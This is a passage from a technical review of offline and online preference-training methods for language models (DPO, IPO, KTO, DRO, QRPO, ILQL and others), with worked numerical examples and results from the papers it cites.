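Filtering worked best, probably because it removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant outputs. But all the prompts were unsafe, and the researchers did not try to keep the models helpful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Displacement may also do little harm in ordinary training, where DPO usually improves models. But Geng and colleagues suspect that a fall in the probability of both outputs explains why one of their models got worse after training on pairs of very good outputs.

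Another approach is to change the loss so that it no longer pushes the rejected output down so hard. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, propose a method called MMPO, which maximises the sum of two terms:

log(e^(s_c) + e^(s_r)) + log σ(s_c − s_r)

Here s_c and s_r are the policy's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected outputs, each plus a constant that depends on the reference model. The first term raises the probability of both outputs, and the second widens the gap between them. Najafi and Fyshe trained models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters and report that the method matches or exceeds DPO on AlpacaEval 2, damages general abilities less, and is less sensitive to β.

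They credit these results to the comparison between the two outputs, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. The second term equals s_c − log(e^(s_c) + e^(s_r)), so the two terms add up to s_c. The rejected output cancels out, and maximising what remains is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen outputs. β affects only the constant, which would explain why its value hardly matters. If so, the experiment shows how much a model can gain by imitating good outputs, but not a new way of learning from pairs. This would fit with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen outputs has a large effect.

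### Unanimous judges and an infinite gap

DPO has a second weakness because it uses the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, a preference of 90% corresponds to a difference of 2.2 between the two hidden scores, 99% to 4.6 and 99.9% to 6.9. No finite difference gives 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best fit is therefore an infinite difference if all judges prefer the same output. In the formula for π*, an infinite difference reduces the probability of the rejected output to zero whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

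Most preference datasets record one verdict per pair, so the record for a pair is usually unanimous even when people would disagree. Suppose 80% of all possible judges would prefer output A to output B. The correct score gap is then 1.4, but fitting a unanimous record exactly requires an infinite gap. Even with three judges, there is a 51% chance that all of them choose A.

The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, but the problem is less severe in practice. Developers usually regularise the reward model by discouraging extreme scores, so the gaps between scores stay finite even for unanimous pairs. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, this imperfect fit keeps the final policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early also helps. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference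 Optimisation* (2024) describes the possible result as a policy that puts all its probability on one output.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO) as a solution. Instead of a score without an upper limit, IPO maximises the probability that the policy's output beats one from the logging policy, again with a KL penalty. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous pairs no longer overwhelm the penalty. The loss for a single recorded pair is

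loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

where h is DPO's margin before multiplication by β. With β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, at which the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one are about 148 times as high as under the reference model.

In the worked example, h is 0 at the start, 4 at the earlier point and 10 at the later point, so the IPO loss is 25, 1 and 25. The DPO loss is lowest at the later point, but the IPO loss there is as high as it was before training, and its gradient narrows the gap between the two outputs.

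*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target. If the chosen output is far better than the rejected one, IPO stops separating them too early, and if they are nearly equal, it pushes them too far apart. Several judgements on the same pair would reduce this problem. For example, if one judge in five disagreed, the best value of h would be 3 instead of 5. But most datasets lack repeated judgements.

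IPO also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two outputs but not how far either moves from the reference model. If the log-probabilities in the example fell to −50 and −53, h would be 5 and the loss zero, even though the chosen output would be 22,000 times less likely than at the start. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with both IPO and DPO.

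The original evidence for IPO comes from small artificial problems with a few possible choices. According to the summary in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO could overfit in these tests, while IPO could avoid it. This supports the mathematical argument but does not show how much overfitting affects a large language model trained only briefly.

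### Direct and two-stage training on the same pairs

DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and both methods reach their optimum. In practice their policies differ, and the early comparisons give conflicting results on which method is better.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO in 2023 using Stiennon and colleagues' judgements of summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither policy was trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

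However, the PPO models may have been weak baselines. In a test on film reviews, where the experimenters knew the true reward, DPO outperformed even PPO trained on that reward. This version of PPO didn't use a learned reward model, so its problem was the reinforcement learning. For dialogue, the experimenters took an existing PPO model and could not find a setting in which it beat the same model before PPO training.

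In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO and PPO to train the same starting model, Tülu 2 with 13 billion parameters, on the same pairs. They used at most 60,908 pairs from each of five datasets and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks. Each cell in the table gives the DPO result first and the PPO result second.

| Preference data | Average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
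|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 / 57.3 | 42.4 / 46.4 | 56.2 / 54.2 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 / 55.9 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 58.5 / 55.8 | 67.3 / 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 / 57.9 | 44.2 / 45.9 | 60.0 / 58.0 | 93.4 / 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 / 58.7 | 39.0 / 45.6 | 68.1 / 60.1 | 93.3 / 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 / 62.2 | 45.9 / 47.7 | 69.3 / 71.5 | 91.9 / 91.8 |

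PPO had the higher average on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference, with DPO's averages ranging from 54.7 to 61.0. PPO's 2.9-point lead in coding came mostly from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO made the model worse than it was before training. PPO also led by 2.3 points in safety, but without Chatbot Arena it was 0.2 points behind. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness, mainly because of Nectar.

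Ivison and colleagues note that PPO, despite its advantage, needs more computing power and engineering work than DPO. PPO can benefit from a larger reward model, but in their tests the benefit was narrow. When they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, both trained on UltraFeedback, the policy's GSM8K score rose from 53 to 58, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

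Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain mathematically why neither method is always better. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and study models too limited to represent the right answer.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
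| **Policy cannot** | The two-stage method is at least as good | Either may be better |

If the reward model is too simple, the two-stage method trains the policy towards the wrong goal, while DPO can still learn the right policy from the pairs. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a case where this could matter, because its reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. If the policy is too simple instead, the two-stage method has the advantage, because it can learn the true reward and then look for the best policy the model can represent. DPO fits the pairs as well as it can, which may not produce the highest reward.

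The two-stage method can have another advantage when data is limited. Suppose the true reward depends on only k of the d features of an output. For an artificial task of this kind, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO's error in estimating the reward shrinks no faster than d/n, where n is the number of pairs. A reward model restricted to a few features can achieve about k log d / n. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, this is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants. DPO cannot exploit the reward's simplicity in the same way because it has to express the reward through the policy's probabilities, which distorts the reward's structure.

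Developers can't easily use these results to choose a method, since nobody knows the true reward for a chatbot or how many features it depends on. But the results show that the findings of Rafailov et al. and Ivison et al. can both be right, because the better method depends on the models and the data.

For some languages, developers have collected few preference judgements. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, adapted both methods to such languages by first training a model on pairs in other languages, so that it would perform well after a few further steps on the new language. This model is the reward model in the two-stage version and the policy itself in the DPO version. With only 100 pairs in the new language, their approach improved win rates over standard training by up to 33.4%. They treat the two versions as complementary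 because the methods differ in stability and in how much computation they need.

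## How can a policy learn from scores and single ratings?

DPO needs two outputs for the same prompt so that the term Z(x) cancels, but product logs usually contain only one. Several families of methods can train on single outputs with a score or a thumbs-up, and they differ mainly in how they use the bad outputs.

### Four ways to weight three outputs

Suppose a log contains output A with a score of 1, output B with 0.5 and output C with 0. The simplest methods are variations on supervised fine-tuning. They give each output a weight w and minimise

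loss = −w · log π(y | x)

A positive weight raises the output's probability, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero leaves the output out of training.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (keep scores above 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighting by score | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score minus the mean | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Exponential weights, exp((score − mean)/0.5) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 |

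Filtering works with any kind of record, including a bare thumbs-up, but its results vary. In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2 on 4 million Reddit comments. A toxicity filter scored each comment the model wrote as 0 if it was harmless, −5 if it was moderately toxic and −10 if it was toxic. When the model was trained to imitate all the Reddit comments, its own averaged −3.51. When it was trained to imitate only the non-toxic ones, the average was −0.74. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to imitate only correct programs for LeetCode problems, and the share of test cases it passed fell from 20.9% to 18.8%.

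Weighting by score uses more of the log. If A, B and C all answer the same prompt, raising the probabilities of A and B also lowers C's, since the probabilities add up to 1. But in a product log they usually answer three different prompts, so no competing response limits B's probability. The policy learns B more slowly than A because B's weight is 0.5, but with enough training it will learn B just as thoroughly.

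Of the four methods, only subtracting the mean directly lowers C's probability. With a weight of −0.5, C's loss is 0.5 · log π(C), which falls without limit as C's probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making C less likely, long after this has stopped being useful.

Exponential weights come from the formula for π*, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, here with β = 0.5. If the three outputs answer the same prompt and are equally common in the log, imitation with these weights gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. This distribution is π* for a reference model that gives each output a probability of one third. However, all the weights are positive, so if C is the only logged output for its prompt, training makes it more likely even though it has the worst possible score.

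### Correcting for what the logging policy chose to show

A log contains many copies of the responses that the logging policy was likely to write. Suppose that responses A, B and C all answer the same prompt, and that the logging policy wrote A 10% of the time, B 30% and C 60%. Over 1,000 uses, the average score is 0.25. A developer wants to know what the average score would be under a new policy that writes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

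Inverse propensity scoring answers this by multiplying each score by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

estimated score = average of δ · π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

Here δ is the recorded score and μ is the logging policy. Each of the 100 records of A has a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1), each record of B has a weight of 1, and each record of C has a weight of 1/3. The estimate is (100 · 5 · 1 + 300 · 1 · 0.5 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.65, which is the new policy's true average. The developer can also train the policy to maximise this estimate. An output with a score of 0 contributes nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

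The method requires the system to log each output's probability as well as its score, and its estimates become erratic when the policies differ greatly. If the logging policy had written A only once in 1,000 uses, that one record would count 500 times, and an accidental thumbs-up could move the estimate by 0.5.

Reweighting fails when a product always shows its most probable output. The log then contains 1,000 records of C and none of A or B, and no weight can make up for the missing records. Because C was certain to appear, μ is 1 and the formula reduces to δ · π(y | x), with no correction. In their 2020 overview, Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that this kind of learning is impossible in general if the logging policy never explores.

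Even when each prompt has only one rated output, the policy can still learn something by comparing ratings across prompts, because their outputs share words. If users rate translations with one word for "case" highly for phone cases and poorly for violin cases, the policy can learn where that word fits, although no user saw two translations of the same title. This variety depends on which prompts happen to arrive, so it may be missing where it would help most.

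### Repairs for logs without alternatives

Suppose that A, B and C are each the only logged output for a different prompt. Training on δ · π(y | x) then has a perverse best solution, in which both A and B get a probability of 1. In general, the policy learns to repeat every logged output with a score above zero, however low. Kreutzer and colleagues mention that developers can lower the learning rate and stop training before this happens, and also describe three changes to the objective.

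Self-normalisation divides the total by the sum of the probabilities:

Σ δ · π(y | x) / Σ π(y | x)

With A and B at 1 and C at 0, this gives 1.5/2 = 0.75. With A at 1 and the other two close to 0, it gives almost 1. The policy now scores higher when it makes B less likely, because putting probability on a mediocre output lowers the average. The estimate is slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. Kreutzer and colleagues report that self-normalisation worked with real human feedback in semantic parsing, the task of turning questions into database queries.

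Subtracting a baseline has the same effect. Training keeps a running average of the scores and subtracts it from each one, as in the third row of the table, so outputs with below-average scores become less likely.

The third repair is a reward estimator, a model trained on the log to predict the score of any output. Its predictions, written δ̂, enter the objective in two places:

(δ − δ̂(y)) · π(y | x) + Σ δ̂(y′) · π(y′ | x)

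The sum covers new outputs y′ that the policy writes for the prompt. If the estimator predicts 0.3 for C, the real score of 0 gives a correction of −0.3. If it predicts 0.8 for an output that no user ever saw, training raises that output's probability. This objective worked best in the early translation experiments, but those used simulated feedback. The reward model trained on eBay's real star ratings overrated translations with serious errors. Sampling new outputs also means that training is no longer strictly offline.

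### Discarding outputs that are worse than expected

A single average is a crude baseline when some prompts are harder than others. A score of 0.5 may be excellent for a difficult proof and poor for a simple greeting. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, therefore estimate a separate baseline for each prompt. Their method, A-LoL, first trains a small add-on to the reference model to predict V(x), the average score that the reference model's own outputs would get for prompt x. The difference between the recorded score and this prediction is the advantage. Each output then gets the weight

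w = [score − V(x)] · π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

For B, the advantage is +0.2 if V(x) is 0.3 and −0.3 if V(x) is 0.8. The ratio corrects for the policy's movement away from the reference model, as in inverse propensity scoring. A-LoL keeps the ratio in a narrow range around 1 so that training stays stable. It also discards every output with a negative advantage. This avoids the endless push against bad outputs, but the policy learns nothing from them. A-LoL can use any record with a score for a single output, and that score can be a sum of several scores.

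Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, where annotators had chosen between two outputs. They used only the chosen outputs, scored them with a reward model and discarded about a third. A larger reward model then scored the trained policies. The starting model, a Llama with 7 billion parameters, averaged 44.7, and training it to imitate the chosen outputs raised this to 51.9. Weighting the outputs by score gave 54.8, and the three best versions of A-LoL reached 57.3 to 57.9. DPO, which used both outputs of every pair, reached 58.6, but its outputs were about 50% longer than A-LoL's. When human judges compared outputs for safety, one version of A-LoL beat the dataset's chosen outputs 63% of the time and DPO beat them 53% of the time, but each figure is based on fewer than 50 comparisons.

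A second experiment tested how much A-LoL could learn from poor data. Baheti and colleagues trained one model on Reddit replies with many upvotes and another on replies with many downvotes. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety. The best version of A-LoL raised the reward from 2.93 to 3.28 after discarding 36% of the upvoted replies, and from 2.87 to 3.18 after discarding 48% of the downvoted ones. The downvoted replies thus still included many worth imitating, at least according to the five scores, which were used for both training and testing.

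### Learning the value of each token

Snell and colleagues use bad outputs differently. Their method, implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), trains a model to predict an output's final score from the text so far. It estimates Q(h, a), the expected final score if the next token after text h is a, and V(h), the value of the text before that token is chosen. The model learns both from the fixed log alone. C is as useful for this as A, since the model has to learn which words lead to low scores.

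ILQL deliberately sets V(h) above the average value of the continuations in the log. Suppose the log contains three continuations of the same opening, with values of 1, 0.5 and 0. Ordinary training would set V to the average, 0.5. ILQL penalises underestimates more than overestimates. If underestimates count nine times as much, V settles at about 0.86, close to the value of the best continuation. This matters when an opening usually leads to bad outputs but occasionally to the best ones. Snell and colleagues give the example of film reviews where most sentences that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most enthusiastic ones also begin that way. A policy guided by averages would avoid this opening, while one guided by V can use it and then choose the right continuation.

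ILQL does not retrain the policy on these values. A separate model imitates the whole log, and the values adjust its probabilities as it writes:

π(a | h) ∝ π_log(a | h) · exp(k · [Q(h, a) − V(h)])

Here π_log is the imitating model and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Snell and colleagues also tried building the values into a policy through exponential weights. Their best result with this method was nearly as good but depended much more on the settings.

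On the Reddit comments, ILQL reached a perfect average of 0 for toxicity, compared with −0.74 for filtering. Another test gave 10 points to each comment that a classifier predicted would get more upvotes than downvotes, and 0 to any other. ILQL scored 9.83, filtering 7.06 and plain imitation 4.87, though these scores do not show how real readers would have reacted. A simpler version without the optimistic estimates also reached 0 for toxicity but scored only 6.23 for upvotes, which suggests that avoiding toxic words takes less planning than getting upvotes.

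The experiments date from 2022 and used very small models. ILQL took about twice as long to train as imitation and needed a second network when generating text, which would require considerable extra computation for a large chatbot. Snell and colleagues also warn that it may fail if nearly all of the logged examples are bad.

### Asking for a high score

A policy can also train on bad outputs without harm if they are labelled as bad. In score-conditioned training, the developer puts each output's score into the prompt. The policy learns to write A after "score 1", B after "score 0.5" and C after "score 0". When the policy is used, the prompt always contains "score 1". This method needs only supervised fine-tuning and works with scores or thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings. Nvidia's SteerLM (2023) conditions on several scores at once, for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, so a user can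 ask for a different mixture of these qualities.

By 2025, researchers were also conditioning on written feedback. During training, they put a comment such as "accurate, but far too long" before the output it describes. When the trained policy is used, the developer supplies the comment that the next output should deserve. Written comments can include the reasons for a judgment, which a single score leaves out. However, the policy has to infer how outputs with good and bad comments differ, and it may have seen few outputs that deserved unreserved praise.

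Early tests of conditioning on scores gave middling results. Snell and colleagues had a model ask questions to identify a picture, with a penalty for each turn and each question answered yes or no. Conditioning on the total score gave −6.70, better than filtering (−7.48) and plain imitation (−10.85) but worse than ILQL (−5.57). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared conditioning on a good or bad mark with DPO on models of up to 30 billion parameters, using GPT-4 to judge their outputs against the dataset's own good outputs. DPO at least matched the dataset's outputs with Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, while conditioning fell short at every size.

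### KTO and the thumbs-up

Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) for binary feedback. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They also found that losses weigh more, by a factor of 2.25 for the median person in their experiments. Let d be the change in an output's log-probability since the start of training, log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]. KTO gives each output a value:

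- thumbs-up: λ_D · σ(β(d − z))
- thumbs-down: λ_U · σ(β(z − d))

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, averaged over all records. The reference point z estimates the KL divergence, the average of d over the policy's own outputs. A good output therefore has to gain more than the policy's outputs do on average, and a bad one has to gain less. The weights λ_D and λ_U can correct an imbalance between good and bad ratings. If a log has ten thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, making λ_U ten times as large as λ_D gives both kinds of feedback the same total weight.

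KTO lowers the probability of bad outputs only up to a point, whereas subtracting a mean lowers it without limit. The slope of σ is steepest in the middle and flattens out on both sides, so the push fades once a bad output has become unlikely enough. It also fades when a good output has become very unlikely. If β = 0.1, z = 0 and the log-probability of an output with a thumbs-up has fallen by 40, the push to raise it again is only about a fourteenth as strong as at the start. DPO would push almost as hard as it can on a pair that it ranked this badly wrong. KTO therefore learns little from records that contradict the rest, which is an advantage when a log is full of accidental clicks but a drawback when those records are correct.

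To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad output. They reported in 2024 that KTO matched or exceeded DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and still matched it with up to 90% fewer good outputs. This was surprising because splitting the pairs removes the record of which outputs belonged together. An even cruder method, an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every good output and −1 for every bad one, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

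Several papers extend KTO. *Step-KTO* (2025) applies binary marks to the steps of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same loss for programs. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts KTO to models that do not write from left to right and whose exact output probabilities are hard to calculate. It estimates these probabilities and reports win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets, as scored by an AI judge.

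### Regression on the score itself

With scores, a developer can give each output an exact target by putting the score in place of the reward in the equation behind DPO. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, keep the term β log Z(x), which DPO cancels, and train a second network, V(x), to estimate it. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

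½ · (score − V(x) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)])²

If A, B and C are equally likely answers to one prompt and β = 0.5, the correct V is 0.65. The target probability is then 2.0 times the original for A, 0.73 times for B and 0.27 times for C. This gives 67%, 24% and 9%, the same probabilities that exponential weights lead to. Unlike exponential weighting, DRO lowers C's probability even if C is the only logged output for its prompt, provided that V(x) is accurate. It stops when C reaches its target, and if C falls too far, the loss pushes it back up.

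Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback's scores, using T5 models, an older family from Google. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO's outputs won 63.4% of the time for the model with 770 million parameters and 57.5% for the one with 3 billion. The comparison somewhat favours DRO, because KTO can't use scores. Richemond and colleagues had to label each output good or bad for KTO, depending on whether its score was above the average for its batch, and these labels left out how good or bad it was. Both models are also very small by current standards, and DRO's lead was smaller for the larger one.

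DRO's weak point is its second network. When that network shared parameters with the policy, the win rate over the starting model fell from 76.6% to 55.5%. Estimating Z(x) directly, by sampling outputs and averaging exp(score/β), is infeasible because a few rare outputs with very high scores dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples when β = 0.1 and scores are normally distributed.

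Their own method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), avoids the problem by changing the score. It replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's outputs for the same prompt that score no higher. An output that beats or equals 90% of them gets 0.9. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and for an even spread Z has an exact value:

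Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

The loss is then a squared error like DRO's, with β log Z in place of V(x) and no second network. For β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so training raises the probability of only those outputs that score higher than at least 77% of the reference model's. If the reference model's scores are spread evenly, so that A, B and C have quantiles of 1, 0.5 and 0, A's target probability is ten times its original one. C's is about a two-thousandth of its original, and B's is about a fifteenth, even though B is an average output.

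Before training, the developer finds the quantiles by having the reference model write extra outputs for each prompt and scoring them all. QRPO therefore needs a reward model or an automatic test, and users' ratings alone are not enough. One to three reference outputs per prompt were enough when a stronger model had written the training outputs, probably because those outputs scored higher than nearly all the reference outputs. When the reference model had written the training outputs, using more reference outputs gave better results.

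### Does it hurt to turn scores into pairs?

A preference pair records which output is better but not by how much, so two programs that pass 90% and 80% of their tests make the same pair as two that pass 90% and none. Two programs that pass every test make no pair, although both are worth learning from. Matrenok and colleagues measured the effect of discarding this information by training with the same reward model's scores in different forms. DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that corrects for output length, used only which output in a pair had the higher score. REBEL used the difference between the two scores, and QRPO used the quantile of each score. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on two chat datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, and the share of LeetCode tests passed.

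| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO did best with Llama, but with Mistral it was about level with SimPO. Its lead over DPO on LeetCode was 2.5 points, with error margins of 1.0 and 1.4. REBEL's results suggest that keeping the size of the score gap between two outputs is not enough, since it did no better than DPO on most of these tests and clearly worse on two. QRPO's advantage may instead come from giving each output its own target. When both outputs in a pair are better than what the policy writes, QRPO can raise the probability of both, while a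 method that compares them still lowers the probability of one.

Training on preference pairs also lost the reward model's correction for length. The model's developers had trained it not to favour long outputs, but on Magpie-Air, the Llama policies trained with DPO and SimPO became biased towards them, while those trained with REBEL and QRPO did not. A yes-or-no preference may contain too little information to preserve the correction. QRPO may not avoid the bias on every dataset, however. On UltraFeedback, adjusting for length lowered its Llama policy's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, so the policy's outputs were probably long.

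The scores in this evidence come from a reward model or a set of tests, so they do not depend on an annotator's scoring habits. Matrenok and colleagues also left out KTO, because it did worse than DPO and SimPO in earlier comparisons, and left out DRO, because it has no open implementation. Their results therefore do not show which method a developer should use for a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

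## Does it matter which model wrote the judged outputs?

Each judgement directly concerns only one stored output, but training changes what the policy writes. The policy may therefore write outputs unlike any that anyone has judged.

Suppose a model writes short, medium and long summaries equally often, but the dataset contains only short and medium ones. Annotators prefer the medium ones because the short ones leave out important points. Nobody has judged a long summary, so the dataset has no examples of padding being marked down. If the policy learns only that longer is better, training that makes medium summaries 2.7 times as likely as short ones also makes long ones 2.7 times as likely as medium ones. The probabilities change from 33% each to 9% for short, 24% for medium and 67% for long. The policy now mostly writes padded summaries, and it writes the medium ones that annotators preferred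 less often than before, as in likelihood displacement.

The same process can also improve a policy. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which the output missing from the data is the best of the three, and DPO still trains the policy to produce it. But a developer cannot tell from the stored pairs which case applies.

### How much of the output space must the data cover?

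Coverage is how far the dataset contains the kinds of output that the trained policy would produce. Song and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the stored outputs, and measure coverage by the smallest number C for which

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

holds for every prompt and output. If the policy writes some output 20% of the time and the reference model writes it 1% of the time, C is at least 20. Global coverage requires the limit to hold for every possible policy. Local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

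Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO, which train offline on pairs, need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, meaning judged outputs of every kind that any policy might write. Reinforcement learning against a reward model samples fresh outputs and needs only local coverage, meaning judged outputs of the kinds that a policy near the reference model might write. The difference comes from the KL constraint, since only reinforcement learning penalises drift in the policy's new outputs.

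A very small error in the rewards can make the policy write outputs that the reference model never writes. Suppose the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C, and the best policy would write A 60% of the time and B 40%. With β = 0.1, suppose DPO underestimates the rewards of both A and B by 0.01. The policy then writes A 54% of the time and B 36%, and nearly 10% of its outputs are C. The DPO loss is the same as for the best policy, because A is still 1.5 times as likely as B.

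Real language models give every output some probability, but there are so many possible outputs that global coverage would require a C too large for DPO's guarantee to be useful. DPO can still succeed without a useful guarantee, since it often generalises well from the outputs it has. The guarantee for reinforcement learning requires the reward model's scores to stay within fixed limits, which developers can enforce by clipping the scores. This guarantee can also be weak, because C can become very large even for policies with a modest KL divergence.

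### Online and offline training from the same judgements

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment that started both from the same preference judgements. They took four public preference datasets and had an 11-billion-parameter model relabel every pair, as a substitute for human judges. For offline training, they applied the IPO loss directly to these pairs. For online training, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The policy then repeatedly generated new pairs of outputs, the preference model chose between them, and the researchers updated the policy on those choices with the same IPO loss.

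Online training produced better policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best policies were better on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpful conversation than for the other two datasets. Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more kinds of output | Store all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on data from Chatbot Arena |
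| The stored outputs are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The preference model recognises better outputs more reliably than an offline policy does | Compare accuracy on pairs with the quality of new outputs | The preference model is more accurate, but a policy's accuracy does not predict its quality |
| The loss compares two outputs | Only imitate the better output in each pair | The gap remains, except on data from Chatbot Arena |
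| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | The gap narrows slowly |

The first test is the most informative because it changes only the order of the stored pairs. Offline training on the pairs in their original order would repeat every update of the online run, but shuffling them removed most of the advantage. A little shuffling did no harm, so the judged outputs should come from a recent version of the policy, though not necessarily the current one.

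Coverage explains part of the gap in some conditions. When the policy was trained only to imitate the better output in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data came closer to online training on two of the three datasets.

The apparent conflict between these results and Song and colleagues' theory comes from two different meanings of coverage. The shuffled dataset contains everything that one online policy wrote while it was learning. Global coverage also requires the outputs that a different policy might write. A policy trained on the shuffled data may well develop differently from the online one, and it can then write outputs that the dataset lacks, with no new judgements to correct it.

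In another test, Tang and colleagues found that offline training worked better when at least one output in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs that combined outputs from two later versions of the online policy were less useful, even when one version was clearly better than the other. The original pairs were also hard to improve on, probably because the starting model had learned to imitate the outputs in them.

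This result qualifies Pan and colleagues' finding that improving the chosen output in each pair helps most. The finished online policy wrote excellent outputs, but offline training on them hardly helped. Perhaps these outputs were too different from what the starting model would write, or the two outputs in each pair were too similar in quality. Outputs from other models can still work well, as Geng and colleagues showed when they trained a Llama-based model on pairs from small Qwen models.

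The experiment may favour online training because its judge was a model, which another model of the same type may imitate more easily than it could imitate people. But Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so better tuning of the online training could have widened the gap.

### Why can more training make a policy worse?

Training longer on fixed judgements usually improves the policy at first and then makes it worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Paying people to judge thousands of outputs at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true scores. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models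 on 90,000 of them. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model, without a KL penalty.

The small reward models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed the curve

true score = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20. The score falls back to zero when the divergence reaches about 148, so the policy is then no better than before training.

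According to Gao and colleagues, training against a reward model goes wrong mainly because the reward model misjudges unfamiliar outputs. If longer outputs were always better in the dataset, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops being useful. Some of the training also exploits random errors in the scores.

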